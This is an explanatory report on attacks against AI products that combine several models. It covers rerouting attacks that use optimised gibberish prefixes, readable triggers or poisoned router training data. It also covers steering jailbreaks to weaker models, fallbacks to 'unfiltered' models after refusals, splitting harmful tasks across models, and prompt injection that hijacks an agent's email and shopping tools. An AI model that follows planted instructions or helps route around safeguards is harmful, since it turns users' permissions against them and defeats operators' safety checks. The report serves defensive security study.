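# Security of AI systems that combine several models: routers, fallbacks and ensembles

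## How systems combine several models, and what an attacker can aim at

Many AI products that look like a single model to their users contain several. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write answers to written requests. An operator, meaning the company that runs the product, can put two or more such models behind one chat window and have software choose which one answers. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was a network of weaker, cheaper models and stronger, more expensive ones, with a component that picked among them, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). Many users took it for one model when it launched.

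An attacker can try to fool the software that chooses which model answers, and the model that answers may refuse less often, or follow planted instructions more readily, than the one the operator had in mind.

### Why operators use several models

The main reason is price. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) use hypothetical prices within the commercial range of September 2026. A top model costs $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $30 per million output tokens, which is 25 times as much as a small model at $0.20 and $1.20. They argue that the small model often does just as well on the easy requests that make up most traffic. In an early demonstration, LMSYS's *RouteLLM* (2024), one router kept 95% of GPT-4's performance on a set of open-ended questions while sending only 26% of them to GPT-4.

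Combining models can also make a system faster. Microsoft, which sells a router on its Foundry cloud platform, points out that small, fast models reduce the average waiting time if they handle the simple requests. A product that can send requests elsewhere can also keep working when a provider is down or has reached its cap on requests per minute. Models have different strengths, and Moslem and Kelleher (2026) conclude in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that a well-designed system can outperform the best single model in it. For safety, some operators send requests that trip a check to a less capable model.

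*Mixture-of-experts* models are a separate subject, despite the similar vocabulary. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them within one computation. Elbakoury and colleagues distinguish this internal routing, which is trained jointly with the rest of the network and hidden from applications, from routing between models that have their own prices and servers. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), an early study of attacks on routers, instead groups both under "control planes", its term for anything that orchestrates LLMs. For security, the separation seems the better choice, because the experts inside one model are trained and tested together, while separate models can come from different companies with different ideas of what to refuse.

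### A request meets a router

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant whether a supplier contract allows an early exit, and attaches the contract. The assistant can search company files and send email.

A router is a component, usually a small classifier, that reads a request and chooses which model answers it. Microsoft sells one that reads the whole request: the system message (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. Before any model starts answering, the router estimates which one in the pool would do best and forwards the request there. Here it would see a long document and a legal question, and probably pick an expensive model.

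The standard rule for the choice comes from Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, the paper behind the open-source software that LMSYS presented. It assumes two models, a strong one (more capable and dearer) and a weak one (less capable and cheaper). The words say nothing by themselves about safety. For a request q the router predicts the chance that the strong model would give the better answer, and compares it with a threshold α between 0 and 1 that the operator sets:

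- if P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α, the strong model answers;
- if P(strong model wins | q) < α, the weak model answers.

The prediction comes from data on which answers people prefer. Ong and colleagues used about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, and added comparisons labelled by GPT-4 or by checking against known correct answers.

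In this example, a router predicts chances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80 for ten requests. The threshold alone determines which of two models receives each request. The cost column below uses the formula of Elbakoury and colleagues, with a price ratio of 25 to 1 between the models and requests of equal length.

| Threshold α | Requests to the strong model | Cost, as a share of sending everything to the strong model |
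|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 14% |
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 8 of 10 | 81% |

At a threshold of α = 0.30, a request that scores 0.25 goes to the weak model, and any rewording that adds 0.05 to its score sends it to the strong one. Requests that score near the threshold are the easiest to redirect. A *rerouting attack* tries to change which model the system chooses. It is upward if it aims for a stronger model and downward if it aims for a weaker one.

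Operators usually pick α by running sample traffic through the router and choosing the value that gives the split they want, so α depends heavily on the sample. The instructions for RouteLLM give 0.11593 as the value at which one of its routers sends half of the Chatbot Arena questions to GPT-4. For the same type of router, *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports even-split values of about 0.24 on multiple-choice exam questions, 0.26 on school mathematics, and 0.10 on a set of harmful prompts. An operator who calibrated on Chatbot Arena would therefore send more than half of the exam questions to the strong model and at least half of the harmful prompts to the weak one, even if no attacker tried to manipulate the router. The gap between 0.10 and 0.116 is small, and the harmful set consists of only 50 questions in five versions each, so the direction may not hold elsewhere,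 but a split measured on ordinary traffic does not show where harmful traffic will go.

Commercial routers with larger pools use variants of the rule. By default, Microsoft's router picks the cheapest model whose quality is within a small range, for example 1% to 2%, of the best model for that prompt. A cost-saving mode widens the range to around 5% to 6%, and a quality mode ignores price.

All of these rules need a router that can tell requests apart, and a router can be right on average without doing so. Elbakoury and colleagues give a case in which the cheap model is correct on 90% of requests and the expensive one on 99%. The router can't tell the requests apart, so it predicts a 0.90 chance that the cheap model will be correct on each one. Those predictions are right on average, but to get 98% of answers correct overall, the operator must send about 89% of requests to the expensive model,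 which leaves almost no saving.

### The same request in a cascade, a fallback chain and a vote

A cascade is a sequence of models, cheapest first, in which a decision module accepts an answer or passes the request on. In FrugalGPT, a well-known cascade, the contract question would go first to the cheapest model, which drafts a reply. A scoring component rates the draft and passes the question to the next model only if the rating is poor. Moslem and Kelleher describe versions in which the small model rates its own answer, and versions for programming tasks that run the draft against tests. Because the choice depends on an answer, an attacker has to influence what the cheap model writes or how the module scores it. When a question reaches the top model, the operator pays for every model used along the way. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a study of attacks on cascades, argues that examining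 a cascade's components one at a time cannot establish its security, because its decisions depend on how the components behave together.

A fallback is a switch to another model because the first failed, was unavailable, or was barred from answering by a safety check. *Model Fallbacks*, from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, describes the usual method. A developer lists models in order of priority, and an error from one sends the request to the next. A long contract, for example, might exceed the first model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) and so go to the second. Downtime, rate limits and moderation flags also trigger the switch. OpenRouter's reliability guide describes the remedy for a moderation refusal as a move to an "unfiltered model". This is a way to keep requests succeeding, as the company says, but it also means that a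 refusal can send a request to a model with fewer restrictions.

OpenRouter switches to another model when a refusal comes back as an error, but it treats a refusal written as an ordinary reply as a success. Developers can also choose substitutes according to the cause of the failure. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the manual of a widely used open-source tool, describes how to set one list of substitute models for content-policy errors, another for over-long requests, and a third for everything else.

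OpenRouter also switches between providers of the *same* model by default. This is mostly harmless, but its guide mentions blocking a provider that serves an "over-quantized" copy, meaning one whose numbers are rounded too coarsely to save memory, so two copies with the same name may behave differently.

In an ensemble, several models answer or judge the same input, and the system combines their outputs, for example by vote. If three models read the contract and two find that it allows an early exit, the system answers yes. LLM-Blender, which Moslem and Kelleher describe, instead ranks the candidate answers by comparing them in pairs, then has another model merge the best ones. In a *mixture-of-agents*, the models read one another's answers before a final model writes the result, so any one of them can influence the others. An ensemble runs several models on each request, so it saves less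 money than a router, and an attacker can reach those models without having to steer the request.

Real products mix these arrangements. Microsoft's router automatically falls back to the next most suitable model when its first choice is unavailable, so the contract question could pass through a router and then a fallback in one call.

### Parts that a single-model system lacks

A system that combines several models has more parts for an attacker to aim at than a product built on one model. It adds a selection rule, extra models, a hand-over of context and permissions, and very often a gateway. Ensembles also add a rule for combining the models' outputs.

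The selection rule may be a threshold, a decision module or a list of errors. Shafran and colleagues treat its robustness as a separate security property, *control plane integrity*, which means that hostile queries should not be able to subvert the choice of which models run. Their formal definition starts from a policy, for instance that the strong model may handle at most a fraction ε of requests. An attack succeeds when its inputs break the policy, even if every answer is correct, in which case ordinary tests of answer quality would miss the attack.

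A *reachable model* is any model that can answer a user's request under some condition the system allows, including a substitute that runs only during outages. The set of reachable models can be large, and it can change. Microsoft's published list for its router had 28 models from five developers before a refresh in summer 2026. InfoQ reported in *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) that the refresh added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and dropped four older models. Customers on the default settings received the new pool without redeploying. In the same report, the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis warned that a new model can alter refusal behaviour and the choice of tools while the response format stays identical. Customers can avoid unplanned changes by fixing a subset of approved models, which also limits which models a fallback can use. InfoQ expects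 that most customers have not changed this setting.

When a conversation moves to another provider partway through, the new model cannot decrypt the hidden reasoning that the old one produced on earlier turns. LiteLLM drops that reasoning, though in some formats it keeps a readable summary, and the new model reasons afresh. If the first model had worked out over several turns what a user was trying to do, that inference may be lost. Permissions, however, tend to carry over. An *agent* is a system in which a model acts through tools over many steps, and Microsoft advertises that its router can choose a different model for each step. Unless the operator ties permissions to particular models, a permission such as sending email passes to whichever model takes the step.

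When models vote on a request, the voting rule determines how many of them an attacker must deceive. Under a majority vote of three models, the attacker must deceive two. If any one of the three can block a request, an attacker who wants a request approved must deceive all three, but an attacker who only wants to obstruct legitimate users needs to deceive just one. When a final model writes the answer instead, there is no fixed number, because the outcome depends on how that model interprets the texts it is given.

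A gateway is software or a service that passes requests to model providers and may choose the model. A *relay* is a gateway that a third party runs. LiteLLM offers its gateway as one interface to more than 100 providers, with access keys, budgets, routing, fallbacks and safety filters. A gateway handles the text of the requests and often holds the credentials to pay for them. It is also a point of failure, as when a database outage of about 50 minutes took down OpenRouter's routing layer in August 2025. The customer usually learns which model answered from a field in the response that the gateway passes on, so this information is reliable only if the gateway's operator is honest.

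### What attackers want and where they stand

Zhang and colleagues sort rerouting attacks by three aims: raising cost, lowering quality, and bypassing safety. Agents add a fourth aim, influencing the model's actions, which an attacker may care about more than what it writes. An attacker's position partly explains their aim.

| Goal | Typical position | Model the attacker would like to reach |
|---|---|---|
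| Raise the operator's cost, or get strong answers cheaply | User | The dearest or most capable |
| Lower the quality of other people's answers | Operator of an intermediary | The least capable |
| Obtain forbidden help | User | The one that refuses least |
| Hijack an agent's actions | Author of content the model reads | The one that most readily follows planted instructions |

An attacker can raise the operator's bill by pushing more queries over the threshold for the strong model. If that model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, raising its share of traffic from 5% to 50% multiplies the bill by almost six. Longer requests also increase the cost. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if only 2% of requests go to the expensive model but each is 100 times as long as the rest, the saving from routing is about 1.5-fold, compared with about 17-fold if length is ignored. Shafran and colleagues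 describe a profit motive, which they call arbitrage. If an application charges X per query and direct access to the strong model costs Y, where Y is more than X, a user who can force the strong model every time gains Y minus X on each query.

For quality attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who intercepts a stranger's harmless request and adds text that makes the router send it to a weaker model. This is possible but roundabout, because anyone who can rewrite requests in transit can replace the question itself. A more obvious temptation for an intermediary that is supposed to call an expensive model is to call a cheap one and keep the difference, which doesn't require fooling a router.

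To get forbidden help, an attacker can use a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help its training taught it to refuse. With a single model, the jailbreak has to work on that model, but with several, it may be enough to get the request to whichever is easiest to jailbreak, which isn't necessarily the least capable one.

A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads but the user did not write, such as a web page or a tool result. In the contract example, the supplier could hide a sentence in the file telling the assistant to email out other documents. The employee is then the victim. Routers make this slightly worse because, if the router reads the attached text as part of the request, the same file can influence which model runs and also give that model instructions.

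How much an attacker knows also varies. With *white-box* access, the attacker can see a component's internals, such as the router's numerical weights, and can compute which changes of wording move its score. With *black-box* access, only inputs and outputs are visible. Studies define these categories differently. Shafran and colleagues use "black-box" for an attack built entirely on a substitute router, with no contact with the target before the real attempt, while Zhang and colleagues also consider an attacker who cannot see the weights but can read the router's scores. Deployed systems fall somewhere between these cases. The router Microsoft sells names the chosen model in every response, which operators need for their audits. If an application passes that name on to its users, an attacker can see after each attempt whether the rerouting worked.

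## When the weakest model sets the risk: the reasoning and its limits

Suppose a product has two models. The strong one complies with 5% of harmful requests, meaning that it helps instead of refusing, and the weak one complies with 60%. These figures are illustrative, as are all the percentages below that come without a source. If the router sends 20% of harmful requests to the weak model, the product as a whole complies with

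0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 5% = 16%.

An attacker who can steer 90% of their requests to the weak model gets

0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 5% = 54.5%.

Every ten points of traffic that the attacker moves to the weak model adds 5.5 points of compliance, a tenth of the gap between the two models, even though neither model has changed. The attacker therefore gains from steering only to the extent that the models' compliance rates differ. Steering also can't raise the overall rate above the weak model's 60%.

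Trying both models can. An attacker who puts the same request to each needs only one of them to comply. If their failures are independent, both refuse with probability 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, and the attacker succeeds 62% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because models with similar training probably fall for similar tricks, but here it hardly matters. If the weak model complies with everything the strong one complies with, the figure is 60%, and if they never comply with the same request it is 65%. (Overlap matters much more when several models must fail together, as in a vote.)

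Instead of steering a request to the weak model, an attacker can also keep rewording it until it lands there. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of reaching the weak model, at least one of ten would reach it 89% of the time. This overestimates the attacker's chances, because a router tends to give similar scores to similar wordings.

The steering formula fits at least one experiment well. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strong model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of a set of harmful prompts and the weak one to 76%. If the prompts are split evenly between the models, the formula predicts harmful answers to 43.2% of them, and one of the routers produced 42.8%. An attack that used the router's scores then raised the weak model's share of prompts to 96.2%. For that share, the formula predicts 73.5% harmful answers, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The close match suggests that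 the attack's added text changed which model answered but barely changed how either model behaved. On another router, the same kind of attack backfired slightly, lowering the weak model's share to 47.8% and harmful answers from 40.4% to 39.5%.

### What the argument assumes

The jump from 16% to 54.5% depends on a reachable weak model, an attacker who can steer or retry, and the absence of a shared check after the models. It also depends on the weak model being less safe, which is easy to take for granted.

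An attacker can reach the cheapest model in a cascade without effort, but the decision module must still accept that model's answer. Once it does, the request never reaches the better models, which is why *When Efficiency Backfires* compares a cascade to a chain with weak links. A fallback model that runs only during outages is harder to reach, although an attacker can wait for an outage or perhaps use up a rate limit to trigger the switch.

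Steering requests down to the weak model is harder than the arithmetic suggests. When Shafran and colleagues attacked routers to push requests up to the strong model, only 1.2% of requests on average moved from the strong model to the weak one. They weren't trying to move requests down, so this doesn't measure what a downward attack could do, but it indicates that odd text rarely lowers a router's score by accident. Zhang and colleagues suspect that any added text makes a request look more complex, which would explain why some of their downward attacks had the opposite effect. Attackers who retry face other obstacles, such as account limits and an operator who notices twenty versions of one request. However, they may be able to tell which model answered from the response time or cost.

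A shared check could be a filter that reads every answer, whichever model wrote it. If it stops 90% of harmful answers, the 16% becomes 1.6% and the 54.5% becomes about 5.5%. Steering still multiplies the risk by 3.4, but from a low base, and the attacker's main obstacle is now the filter. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack on the filter that Anthropic, their employer, runs on several of its models. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded the filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model behind the filter. For an attacker with such a method, the success rates return to about 16% and 54.5%.

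The cheap model in a two-model system can be the safer one. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) calculates what would happen if an attacker could force every request onto the cheap model. It uses existing records of agents that had met planted instructions, and measures harm as the share of runs in which the instructions succeeded. Twelve of the thirteen setups shared one cheap model that never obeyed the instructions, so forcing requests onto it reduced harm from 0.27% to zero. The thirteenth used a different cheap model, and harm rose from 0.27% to 5.94%. The paper concludes that the harm from forcing requests onto a model depends on how safe that model is. The evidence is thin because it covers only two cheap models, and the paper assumes an attacker can redirect requests without testing an attack on a router.

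The calculation for a fallback came out the same way. The hypothetical system reran a task on a second model whenever the first failed to flag a planted instruction, and the attacker chose wording that the first model was less likely to notice. Nearly every task went to the fallback anyway, so the result depended on whether the fallback followed the planted instruction in its new wording. The attacker's choice lowered harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points when the possible fallbacks included one particularly resistant model, and raised it by 2.3 to 8.9 points when that model was excluded.

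### Compliance and competence

Zhang and colleagues make the popular argument that a system's security ultimately depends on its weakest model. This argument treats every act of compliance as equally harmful, but a person who wants forbidden help needs an answer that works, so the model must be competent as well as compliant.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes a jailbreak's *success rate* from its *utility*. The success rate is the probability that the model does not refuse, and the utility is the probability that its answer is correct when it does not refuse. Multiplying them gives the share of requests that produce useful help.

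Say the weak model's answers are useful in 10% of the cases where it complies, and the strong model's in 90%. Then

- the weak model gives useful harmful help on 60% × 10% = 6% of requests;
- the strong model gives it on 5% × 90% = 4.5%.

A twelvefold gap in compliance has shrunk to a gap of one third. If the weak model were useful in fewer than 7.5% of cases, the strong model would be more dangerous, even though it refuses 95% of requests. The least robust model, meaning the one easiest to talk into answering, is not necessarily the one that helps an attacker most.

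The 10% depends on both the task and the jailbreak. For a request that a web search could nearly answer, a cheap model might be useful 80% of the time, which puts it at 48%, far ahead of the strong one. To measure the effect of the jailbreak, Nikolić and colleagues used mathematics and biology questions, because bomb instructions are hard to grade. They made models refuse the questions, broke the refusals with eight known jailbreaks, and graded the answers. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that heavily reworked the request cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

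Zhu and colleagues found that this loss is smaller for more capable models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference comes from the 19 jailbreaks that disguise the request in a code, because the small model could not read some codes that a larger model could. A weak model may therefore be less capable to begin with and also lose a larger share of its accuracy when jailbroken.

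However, the loss of ability grew with the amount of text that a jailbreak added. A poorly guarded model may answer the plain question without an elaborate jailbreak, and would then keep whatever ability it has. The study also covers only Claude models, and multiple-choice questions only loosely represent real harmful work.

Multiplying compliance by competence treats the models one at a time, so it misses the risk from combining them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks between models. To obtain code with a deliberate security hole, they had a strong model write a correct program, with no mention of the hole, and then had a weak model add it. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Alone, the strong model had failed because it refused, and the weak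 one because it lacked the skill. The gain was smaller with another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Opus. A GPT-4 model graded the results. Where the split works, the system is riskier than any model in it, so judging the system by its weakest model also understates the risk. Jones and colleagues chose the model for each step themselves, but a router that sorts requests by difficulty might make the same assignment for an attacker, since the harmless step is the harder one.

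### Forbidden information and hijacked tools

Unlike someone who asks for forbidden information, who usually lacks knowledge, an attacker who writes a prompt injection usually lacks authority. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which the agent acts with the user's logged-in authority and planted instructions trick it into using that authority for the attacker. The more tools and permissions the agent has, the more the attacker can do.

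The supplier in the contract example can email a document but can't open the company's files. It only needs the assistant to send one message, and a cheap model can do that about as well as an expensive one. An attack can require even less skill. A dishonest seller might plant text that makes a shopping agent buy a counterfeit instead of the real item, and the agent would use only the tools that the user wanted it to use.

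The table applies the same compliance rates to both kinds of harm, although a real model may resist one much better than the other. It also assumes that each model, once hijacked, carries out the action correctly 95% of the time.

| Situation | Any compliance | Useful forbidden information | Completed hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of requests reach the weak model | 16% | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Attacker steers 90% to the weak model | 54.5% | 5.9% | 51.8% |
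| Attacker tries both, independent failures | 62% | 10.2% | 59.0% |

An attacker who wants information gains almost nothing here by steering requests, but trying both models doubles the yield if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. For hijacked tools, the weakest-link rule holds almost completely, and a model's lack of skill offers little protection. In Bhatti and Vaddina's records, the less safe cheap model completed the user's task in only 30% of runs, yet planted instructions succeeded about 22 times as often when every request went to it as when the router worked normally. Hijacks that need many correct steps probably fall between these two cases. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agent task by an average of 40%.

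Because the damage comes through permissions, a check outside the models can limit it whichever model the attacker has fooled. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that if a defence relies on the model to resist planted instructions, it fails whenever the model does. In a routed product, the failure rate is therefore that of whichever model takes the step. The paper's proposed defence assumes that the attacker will fool the agent. It has the model judge each element of a web page in a separate call, so that an attacker's text can't affect decisions about the rest of the page. It also asks the user before acting on anything a third party placed on the page.

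### The comparison with protocol downgrade

Network engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites, lets the two sides negotiate which version and encryption methods to use. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes *downgrade attacks*, in which someone who controls the network between the two sides interferes with their messages so that they use a weaker mode than they prefer and support.

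One of the 15 attacks they classify, POODLE, exploited a fallback. When a connection failed, some browsers retried with an older protocol version. The attacker discarded the browser's opening messages until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS, and then used a flaw in that version to decrypt parts of the session, such as cookies that may contain passwords.

Much of this carries over to systems that combine models. Developers kept old protocol versions mainly for compatibility, and operators keep cheap models mainly for price, but both leave a weaker option within an attacker's reach. A failure can also trigger the switch in both settings. Many mail servers send messages unencrypted if the attempt to set up encryption fails for any reason, which favours function over security. A fallback chain that passes refused requests to a less restricted model makes a similar trade-off.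 The downgrade is also only the first step of an attack. Alashwali and Rasmussen distinguish broken security from weakened security, in which the connection uses a less preferred mode that nobody can yet break. Similarly, an attacker who reaches the weak model gains nothing until that model does something useful for them.

The main difference is that in TLS both ends are honest and want a strong connection, so they can work together to detect tampering. Each computes a code over the messages it saw, and a mismatch reveals the interference. Attackers have got around that check, for instance by breaking weak keys quickly enough to forge the codes, and TLS 1.3 closed several of those gaps. But a user who attempts a jailbreak is one of the ends, and the request reaches the router exactly as the user wrote it, so an integrity check would not detect any tampering. The comparison fits a dishonest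 relay better, because the relay stands between an honest customer and an honest provider. In that case, a signed statement from the provider naming the model that answered could serve the same purpose as the TLS check.

Protocol versions also have a rough order of safety, so engineers can usually improve security by switching off the oldest, but models in a pool have no such order. In the twelve setups where Bhatti and Vaddina found the cheapest model harmless, removing it would have sent every request to the model that sometimes obeyed planted instructions.

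## Experiments that manipulate routers

How well an attacker can steer requests depends heavily on the router and on whether the attacker wants to reach the strong model or the weak one. In published experiments, putting a short string of gibberish in front of a request usually sent it to the strong model. Attempts to send requests to the weak model worked well on some routers and backfired on others. Much of the evidence comes from four open-source routers that the RouteLLM project released, so the studies agree partly because they tested the same software.

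### Defining a successful attack

Shafran and colleagues test control plane integrity by checking a record of which model answered each request against the operator's policy. For example, if the policy lets the strong model answer at most 60% of requests and the router sends it 49 of 100, the system passes. If an attacker rewords the requests so that 45 of the other 51 also go to the strong model, its share rises to 94% and the system fails.

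The definition covers two kinds of attack. In the easier kind, the attacker can send any request, which is enough for someone who only wants to run up a bill. In the harder kind, the attacker wants particular requests answered and must alter them without spoiling the answers. Shafran and colleagues tested the harder kind, and an attacker who can carry it out can also carry out the easier one.

An operator could also set a safety policy, such as never sending certain requests to the weak model. Shafran and colleagues measured only the cost policy and left the question of whether rerouting helps bypass safety measures for later work.

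### One prefix for every request

The attack adds a ten-token prefix of gibberish to a request. To find the prefix, a program starts with ten copies of the same token. In each round, it picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps whichever version gets the highest score from the router. The search stopped improving after 58 rounds on average and took about half an hour at most on one graphics card.

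The program scores the prefix without a request attached, so the attacker can reuse one prefix for every request. Adding a request after the prefix often lowers the score, but the search pushes the prefix's own score so high that the combination still tends to score above the request alone.

Shafran and colleagues call this setting white-box because the attacker knows the router and its parameters. Zhang and colleagues classify the same method as gray-box because the search only uses the router's scores.

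The four routers work in different ways:

- The *similarity* router compares a request with earlier ones for which people have voted on the answers, and gives the most similar ones the most weight.
- The *matrix-factorisation* router turns each request and each model into a list of numbers, and calculates how well the two match.
- The *BERT* router is a small, older language model that its developers trained further to predict which model would give the better answer.
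- The *LLM* router is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to give each request a score from 1 to 5.

Shafran and colleagues set the threshold for each router and each type of question so that about half of the requests would go to the strong model. They then tried ten prefixes per router on 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice exam questions and 100 school mathematics problems. In an appendix, they reversed the search to find prefixes with the lowest possible score.

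| Router | Weak model's requests that moved up, when the attacker aimed up | Strong model's requests that moved down, when the attacker aimed down |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90–100% | 9–48% |
| Matrix factorisation | 78–100% | 67–78% |
| BERT | 100% | 29–80% |
| LLM | 73–95% | 1–5% |

The ranges cover the three types of question. None of the prefixes in the upward test moved a request down. On the LLM router, the downward attack moved 21% to 55% of the weak model's requests up and almost none down.

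The results for pushing queries up to the strong model don't depend on which two models the router chooses between, because these routers choose before seeing any answer. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as the strong model and a compressed copy of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, as the weak one. This avoided the cost of calling GPT-4 thousands of times.

### Attacking a router without seeing it

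Shafran and colleagues also used prefixes built against one router to attack the other three. On average, 70% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead, compared with 94% when the attacker could see the target router. On exam questions, the success rate ranged from 16%, for prefixes built against the BERT router and used on the matrix factorisation router, to 82%, for prefixes built against the matrix factorisation router and used on the similarity router. Longer prefixes transferred better, averaging 81% at 20 tokens and 84% at 50.

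In this test, an average of only 1.2% of requests moved down by accident, so an attacker can safely add the prefix to every request without first guessing where the router would have sent it.

The four routers were trained on the same collection of human votes, so an attack probably transfers more easily among them than to an unrelated router. Commercial routers are a better test of whether attacks transfer.

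### Asking the router for the strong model

A simpler attack is to tell the router that a request is difficult and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two they wrote themselves and one each written by Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In most cases the instructions worked much worse than the gibberish.

None of the instructions made the matrix-factorisation router move a request up to the strong model. Each instruction moved at least 31% of the strong model's requests down to the weak model, including all of those with mathematics problems. On the BERT router, Gemini's wording moved 98% to 100% of requests up, while GPT-4o's wording moved no mathematics problems up and 95% of them down.

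These routers are classifiers, so they score an instruction as text rather than follow it, and two sentences that mean the same thing to a person can get very different scores. This also makes the 1.2% figure less reassuring, because ordinary English in front of a request can send it to the weak model even when the writer wants the strong one. The operator's standing instructions might have a similar effect if the router reads them along with the request.

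Random, unoptimized strings of ten tokens caused routers to send the strong model between 6% and 97% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the type of question. A user who pastes a messy log file into a chat may therefore get the strong model without trying to.

### Whether the answers get better

The gibberish mostly didn't confuse the model that answered. Some replies remarked on the jumble of characters but still answered the question, and very few refused because of it. This matters because an attacker who wants strong answers at a low price gains nothing if the gibberish confuses the model.

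The gain depends on how much better the strong model is than the weak one. When GPT-4 was the strong model and Mixtral the weak one, the prefix raised the share of correct answers from 62–68% to 85–90% on mathematics problems and from 76–78% to 81–84% on exam questions. Scores on open-ended questions hardly changed. With Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model, scores on exam questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, as expected, since Llama got 66% of them right and Mixtral 64%.

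That pair did improve on mathematics, from 44–50% to 63–67%. But the paper gives Llama's own score on these problems as 57%, and sending more requests to Llama can't by itself raise the system's score above Llama's. The two figures may come from different samples of problems, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The GPT-4 results are better evidence that the attack improves the system's answers.

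### Commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues took the 40 prefixes they had built entirely on the open-source routers and tried them on four commercial routing services, again with the 72 open-ended questions.

Unify was the most vulnerable. It was configured to choose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, and sent about half of the questions to each. Adding prefixes from open-source routers moved 79% to 91% of Mixtral's questions to GPT-4o, depending on the open-source router used, and moved none the other way. The bill for the 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23.

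OpenRouter's automatic router chose among Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without an attack, it sent 96% of the questions to Llama. Nine of the 40 prefixes sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the bill more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. The other prefixes had no effect. The increase was much larger than at Unify because OpenRouter had been sending so few questions to an expensive model. The attack is therefore most damaging to operators whose savings from routing are largest. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the all-or-nothing pattern because the company did not document how its router worked.

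*NotDiamond* resisted the attack better. It already sent 82% of the questions to the strong model, GPT-4o, and the prefixes moved only 15% to 21% of the remaining 13 or so. That means two or three questions moved up to GPT-4o, while one or two others moved down to the weak model. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the strong model, the split was more even, but the prefixes moved only 13% to 16% of the weak model's questions up and 3% to 6% of the strong model's questions down. Out of 72 questions, the net number moved up was about three with o1-mini and close to zero with GPT-4o, though Shafran and colleagues call the attack "still effective" here.

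They excluded the fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it and sent everything to the same one.

These products have probably changed since then, so the numbers are of limited use for judging them today. But they show that an attacker with no knowledge of a commercial router could sometimes control it with a prefix built elsewhere, and that the success rate varied widely between products.

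### Surrogates, readable triggers and poisoned training data

Later researchers looked for attacks that need less access to the target, or access at an earlier stage. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang et al., ACL 2026) steers black-box routers toward expensive models. It uses surrogate routers to stand in for the hidden target, and adds its text at the end of the request instead of the beginning. Shafran and colleagues had compared the two positions for their own attack and found little difference, except that exam questions were somewhat easier to reroute with a prefix.

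*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on finished routers and on their training. One of the attacks on finished routers needs full access to the router. It uses the router's gradients to estimate how each token change would move the score, so the attacker doesn't have to try replacements at random. It also searches for a prefix that works across a whole set of training questions, whereas the search by Shafran and colleagues scores the prefix alone.

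Another of their attacks needs no contact with the target router. The attacker collects questions that several stand-in routers classify as difficult, uses a language model to summarise what the questions have in common, and writes a readable trigger based on the summary. The trigger looks like an ordinary, rather wordy introduction to a question.

An attacker can poison a router's training data by adding examples in which the request contains a particular marker and a particular model gives the better answer. The router then learns to send requests with that marker to that model. Tests on ordinary traffic are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the router behaves normally when the marker is absent. Adding examples to the training data is hard when the data comes from a company's private records, but it may be easier when the router learns from public votes, as the RouteLLM routers did.

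### Raising cost, lowering quality and bypassing safety

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks from both groups on the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They tested each of their three attack goals at up to three levels of access. A white-box attacker can use the router's gradients, a method that worked directly only on the LLM router. A gray-box attacker can read the router's scores. A "box-free" attacker knows nothing about the router and uses readable triggers.

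The third label understates the attacker's access, because Zhang and colleagues chose the difficult questions behind the readable triggers using the same four routers they later attacked. A real outsider would have to use other routers, and might do worse.

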